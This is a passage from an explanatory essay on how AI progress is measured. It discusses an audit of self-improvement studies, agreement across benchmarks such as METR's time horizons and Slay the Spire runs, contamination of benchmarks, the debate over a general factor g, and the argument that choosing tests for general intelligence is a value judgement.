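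Chen, Zhu and Zheng also had a person independently code a random sample of the studies, and a third reader settled disagreements. In this sample, 45% of the self-improvement studies used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. Both shares are lower than in the full set. The difference could be due to chance in a smaller sample, or the readers may have been stricter, so even the audit's percentages may depend somewhat on the judge. In both sets, far fewer studies tested repeated runs than used tasks kept out of selection.

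The audit measures what researchers report, so readers can't tell whether the other 22 procedures improved. It doesn't test Anthropic's claims, but its distinctions help in interpreting them. The share of code that Claude writes describes who did the work, and a better Claude is a better product. A swap test for the company would have to give similar teams the same starting model and computing power, but have one team use last year's Claude and the other use this year's. METR had to estimate AI's share of the acceleration without such an experiment.

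### When many tests agree

A stronger argument for general progress is that models have improved on tests that different people wrote for different purposes. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. METR measures how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model can reliably complete. The Next Web gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

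On many lists of tests that people care about, the best models of late 2026 beat those of 2024 on every test, so they rank higher however Legg and Hutter's formula weights the tests. Often, none of the leading models in a given month beats the others on every test, so their ranking depends on the test or even its settings. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its basic Slay the Spire runs, but at the hardest setting it won 17%, while GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%.

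The tests are less independent than they look, because companies can train their models to do well on popular kinds of benchmark. Models might also do well on a game by relying on information they already have about it. Epoch's researchers tried to check for this by having models play a 2026 sequel to Slay the Spire, about which they had less information. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty, which suggests that it hadn't relied only on information about the old game. Top human players win about 95% of runs at that difficulty, so the result is evidence of both real skill and a large remaining gap.

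Broad agreement also doesn't show that models have one underlying ability called intelligence. Psychologists have long argued over *g*, a single factor that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats a standard criticism of *g*, that several different causes could produce the same pattern of scores. A shared rise in AI benchmark scores could likewise come from one general ability, or from companies improving many separate skills at once. Someone who only wants to know whether to use the newer model may not need to settle this.

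### Choosing a test is a value judgement

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main argument is about the choice of tests. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like "health", it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls behaviour intelligent is also approving of it in some respect. Anyone who defines general intelligence for machines therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, even if the definition looks purely technical.

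OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence by performance at most economically valuable work, which excludes unpaid work such as caring for a relative. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar test based on the share of human jobs that machines can do. In their widely used framework, Morris and colleagues include things people value besides money, but leave out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a physical test, in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee.

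One reply is that a definition can be a convention that lets researchers compare results, like a unit of length. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some definitions start out this way, but they argue that the researchers who write them go on to choose tasks because they consider those tasks valuable. The reply still has some force, because once the tasks are chosen, the results are matters of fact. Whether a robot makes the coffee doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the test. Their argument also doesn't make every choice of task equally good, since a hospital that tested a diagnostic program on poetry would be choosing badly for its own purposes.

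In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and openly admits that this test excludes the physical world, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Mollick's answer for Fable 5.2 is "almost". Wozniak's test, which requires a machine to make a cup of coffee, would measure almost none of the abilities that earned it that answer.
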